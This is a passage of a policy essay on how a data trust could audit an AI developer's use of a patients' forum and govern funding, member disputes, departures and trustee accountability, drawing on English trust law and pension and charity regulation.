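A litigation funder can also put pressure on the person who represents the group. Walter Merricks, who sued Mastercard on behalf of more than 40 million British consumers, agreed in December 2024 to settle for £200 million. His funder was Innsworth, which is now funding the drivers' case against Uber. Innsworth thought the sum far too low, opposed the settlement and began arbitration against Merricks. A tribunal approved the settlement anyway. Innsworth may have been right about the amount, but a trustee who expected arbitration from its funder might refuse a settlement that members would welcome, especially one that offered an audit instead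 of money.

Developer funding can work better than it sounds. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about what users may post, through an irrevocable trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. Meta can't take the money back if the board criticises it, though the board has reason to consider how criticism might affect the next payment. For the forum, the developer could pay for five years of audits when it signed the contract, and an independent body could release the money each year.

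The law firm Pinsent Masons published an argument that a data trust can be trustworthy and still make a profit. This may be true of a trust that markets data, since its customers and members both want it to be competent. It seems less likely for an audit trust, which may serve its members best by finding nothing worth suing over. The trustees should take a fixed salary that doesn't depend on licences, settlements or the number of problems they find.

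The money would probably come from several sources, as is common among the organisations in the Open Data Institute's *Designing sustainable data institutions* (2020). A grant is the most realistic way to start. The Data Trusts Initiative relied on a donation from the Patrick J McGovern Foundation to fund research and pilots. Small fees could then make the trust less dependent on any one foundation.

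### What if members want different things?

Suppose an audit confirms that the developer used the forum's posts, and the developer offers to do one of three things: delete all members' posts from its stored data and leave them out of future training, pay $2 million, or keep the posts and spend the $2 million on improving its model's answers to patients. Of the 100,000 members, 40,000 mainly want deletion, 30,000 want payment and 30,000 want a better model.

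Trustees must be even-handed, but they don't have to give everyone the same. In *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman* (1999), the trustees of a pension scheme with a surplus used it to reduce contributions and improve benefits for people who were still working. Pensioners, who got nothing, complained. The Court of Appeal held that trustees may prefer some beneficiaries to others, provided that they use their power for its proper purpose, consider everything relevant and ignore everything irrelevant.

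The forum's trustees could therefore lawfully choose an offer that most members disliked. They would have to consider, for example, that a member with a rare illness is easier to recognise and may have more to lose if her posts stay in the corpus. They could not count help with their own salaries as a reason to choose payment, and they would have to set aside their opinions of AI companies. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), trustees appointed by the miners' union refused to approve a pension investment plan unless it excluded foreign investments and industries that competed with coal. The judge ruled against them, because trustees must put the beneficiaries' interests ahead of their own political views.

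The Global Solutions Initiative points out that fiduciary decisions become harder to justify as the group of beneficiaries gets broader. A vote looks like a way out, but it may not produce a clear winner. Suppose the members rank the offers like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Deletion | Payment | Better model |
| 30,000 | Payment | Better model | Deletion |
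| 30,000 | Better model | Deletion | Payment |

These rankings are all reasonable. Some people who want their posts deleted would accept money instead, while some who would help other patients would rather delete their posts than sell them. But 70,000 members prefer deletion to payment, 70,000 prefer payment to a better model, and 60,000 prefer a better model to deletion. Whichever offer the trustees choose, a majority would rather have another one. If the trustees hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining offer, they can produce any result by choosing which two offers to put first.

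A vote also can't take away anyone's rights. A member who meets the legal conditions may object to the use of her own posts even if the other 99,999 want the money. And turnout may be low. *From Community Network to Community Data* (2025) notes that as data cooperatives grow, they find it harder to keep members engaged and in control.

The trustees would do better to negotiate an offer that lets each member decide about her own posts. For example, the developer could delete the posts of the 40,000 who want this and still pay $2 million. Half could compensate all 100,000 members for past use, at $10 each. The other half could go to the 60,000 whose posts remain, at about $17 each, and those who want a better model could donate their share to improving it. The developer might pay less if it could keep fewer posts, and the trustees would have to explain this to members before they chose. A vote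 would still be useful for decisions members can only make together, such as whether to spend the trust's reserves on another audit.

Delacroix and Lawrence would let people with different aims join different trusts, which would avoid many of these disputes. But each trust would have to pay for its own audit or share one, and a smaller trust has less bargaining power. Participants in the 2019 workshop on *Data trusts* also asked whether joining several trusts would defeat the trusts' protective purpose. A developer could receive an objection from one trust and a licence from another, both on behalf of bluekettle72. Trusts should therefore ask new members about existing mandates and agree that a person's most recent instruction prevails.

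### People who never joined

Many posts are about more than one person. A mother who wrote "my daughter started on lithium in March" can join the trust, but her mandate does not cover her daughter, who may now be an adult. If the mother wants the post to help other patients and the daughter wants it deleted, the trustees owe loyalty only to the mother. They still have duties to the daughter under data protection law if they hold the post, and they should not license it without the daughter's agreement.

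Delacroix and Lawrence discuss a similar problem with genetic data, which also reveals information about relatives. They suggest a family trust, in which a person entrusts her genome for the benefit of her children. This works when relatives' interests coincide, but it would not settle the dispute over the lithium post, because the trustees would owe loyalty to both women and would have to choose between them or ask a court.

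Some people who wrote on the forum will never join the trust, perhaps because they have not heard of it or are too ill to deal with it. Participants in the 2019 workshop worried that trusts would protect only the people who understood them. *Terms of Care* (2026), which examines data governance by disability communities, reports a concern that data trusts may reinforce existing inequalities of power. For example, if well-informed members had their posts removed, a developer could keep using the posts of people who knew less about their rights.

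One solution is to enrol people automatically, as many countries do with workplace pensions. Delacroix and Lawrence consider publicly funded default trusts for this reason, but warn that such trusts would need an easy way out and regular reviews. Automatic enrolment seems unsuitable for an audit of a patients' forum, because the trustees would have to link usernames to real people who had never agreed to it. The trustees could instead ask the developer to extend any general remedy, such as a filter for health details, to everyone who wrote on the forum. This would take the developer little effort and require no names.

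### Members who leave after a settlement

A member can leave at any time, but if the trustees settled her claim for past use within the terms of her mandate, the settlement still binds her. It does not stop her from sending her own access requests or objecting to future use.

Money is more difficult to handle when a member leaves. Delacroix and Lawrence would let each trust decide what it owes to someone who leaves. Suppose the trustees keep $1 million of a settlement to pay for five annual audits at $200,000 each. After two years $600,000 remains, or $6 for each of 100,000 members. If half the members left and took their $6, the trust would have $300,000 for three audits that still cost $600,000. The deed should therefore keep this money in the trust and give leavers something else, such as the right to receive any later finding about their posts. Members should be able to take payments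 for past use with them, because they have already earned them.

### What could each check on the trustees detect?

Suppose the lead trustee agrees to drop a search of the developer's old backups from the audit. A year later, the developer hires her as a consultant. Confidentiality terms cover the negotiations and most of what the auditor saw, so members know only that the audit found nothing. The usual checks on trustees would lead to very different outcomes for her.

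| Check | What it offers | What it would probably detect here |
|---|---|---|
| Court supervision | A judge can examine secret evidence in private, and give orders | Nothing until someone complains |
| Burden of proof | The trustee has to justify a conflict of interest | The motive for dropping the search, once members learn of the job |
| Removal | New trustees can review the old ones' files | The dropped search, if the files record it |
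| Professional certification | Inspectors can check files without waiting for a complaint | The dropped search, if the developer lets them see the files |
| Insurance | Compensation for careless mistakes | Very little |

Courts have the strongest powers, and Delacroix and Lawrence consider court supervision a major advantage of trusts over contracts. But courts don't monitor trusts. Before bringing a case, a member would need enough evidence to justify the cost, and she might have none if the audit is secret.

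In English law, the rule that trustees must prove their loyalty when challenged is clearest for conflicts of interest and unauthorised profits. But if the lead trustee had dropped the search out of laziness, a member would normally have to prove that the trustee had been careless, which is difficult without the files. Wilson and Reid want companies to bear the burden of proof in certain privacy cases, partly because companies have better access to the evidence. The same reasoning applies to an audit trust, and the deed could require the trustees to justify any decision they kept secret from members.

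A court can remove a trustee without proof of dishonesty, because its main concern is the beneficiaries' welfare. In England, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to everything in a trust can also replace its trustees themselves, but only if they all agree, which is unrealistic in a trust with 100,000 members. The deed should let a much smaller number, perhaps 1,000, call a vote on removing a trustee.

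Members can also leave. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) argues that this disciplines a trust, because one that keeps breaking its commitments will lose its members and bargaining power. This may work for slow replies or high fees, which members notice, but not when trustees drop a search without members knowing.

Certification looks more promising. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest a regulatory or professional body that would train data trustees and set a code of conduct. If it also inspected a random sample of files, it could find misconduct that nobody had suspected. No such body exists, and according to Mills & Reeve's *Structure of a data trust*, a government might not think a public regulator worth the cost.

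Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether trustees should have insurance, because a duty is of little use to members if the trustee can't pay for the harm she causes. The forum's trustees clearly should. If the list linking real names to illnesses leaked and each member could claim €100, the trustees would owe €10 million. But policies generally exclude deliberate dishonesty, so members could not count on insurance to cover the lead trustee's disloyalty.

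Until a professional body exists, the best substitute may be a protector, a person whom some trust deeds appoint to watch over the trustees and, if necessary, dismiss them. The forum's protector would need access to the secure room, the auditor's notes and the trustees' correspondence with the developer. She would publish a short statement each year on whether the trustees had dropped any search and whether she accepted their reasons. The deed should also ban trustees from working for a developer for several years after an audit. The developer would have to share confidential information with one more person, but the protector would not need to see its code or weights.

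### How do pension and charity trustees manage?

Defenders of data trusts can reply that pensions and charities are workable even though their trustees face most of these problems too. Pension trustees look after the savings of people who rarely read the trustees' reports, and the employer that pays for the scheme sometimes has reasons to want a weak trustee. Charity trustees depend on donors and may have to keep some information secret, such as the address of a women's refuge.

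The comparison works well for conflicts among members. *Edge* and *Cowan* were both pension cases, and pension trustees routinely choose between people with different interests. It also works fairly well for funding, since a trustee paid by somebody else can still be loyal to members if the payer can't easily dismiss her or cut her salary.

It works much less well for detecting disloyalty. After the publisher Robert Maxwell died in 1991, investigators discovered that more than £400 million was missing from his companies' pension funds. The checks of the time had failed, but accountants could still measure the loss. When a data trustee drops a search from an audit, the members' posts are all still there, and the trust's accounts may even look better because the audit cost less.

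Pension and charity trustees also have regulators. After the Maxwell scandal, the UK tightened its pension laws, and members of most trustee-run workplace schemes can now nominate at least a third of the trustees. Advisers must report serious breaches to the Pensions Regulator, which can ban trustees. The Charity Commission can open an inquiry into a charity and remove its trustees. A data trust set up as a charity would come under the Commission, but the Commission's staff have little experience of AI training logs and would probably have no right to see the developer's.

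Data trusts could copy some of these rules without waiting for legislation. Members could elect a third of the forum's trustees, and the auditor's contract could require her to tell the protector if a trustee asked her to drop a search or soften a finding.
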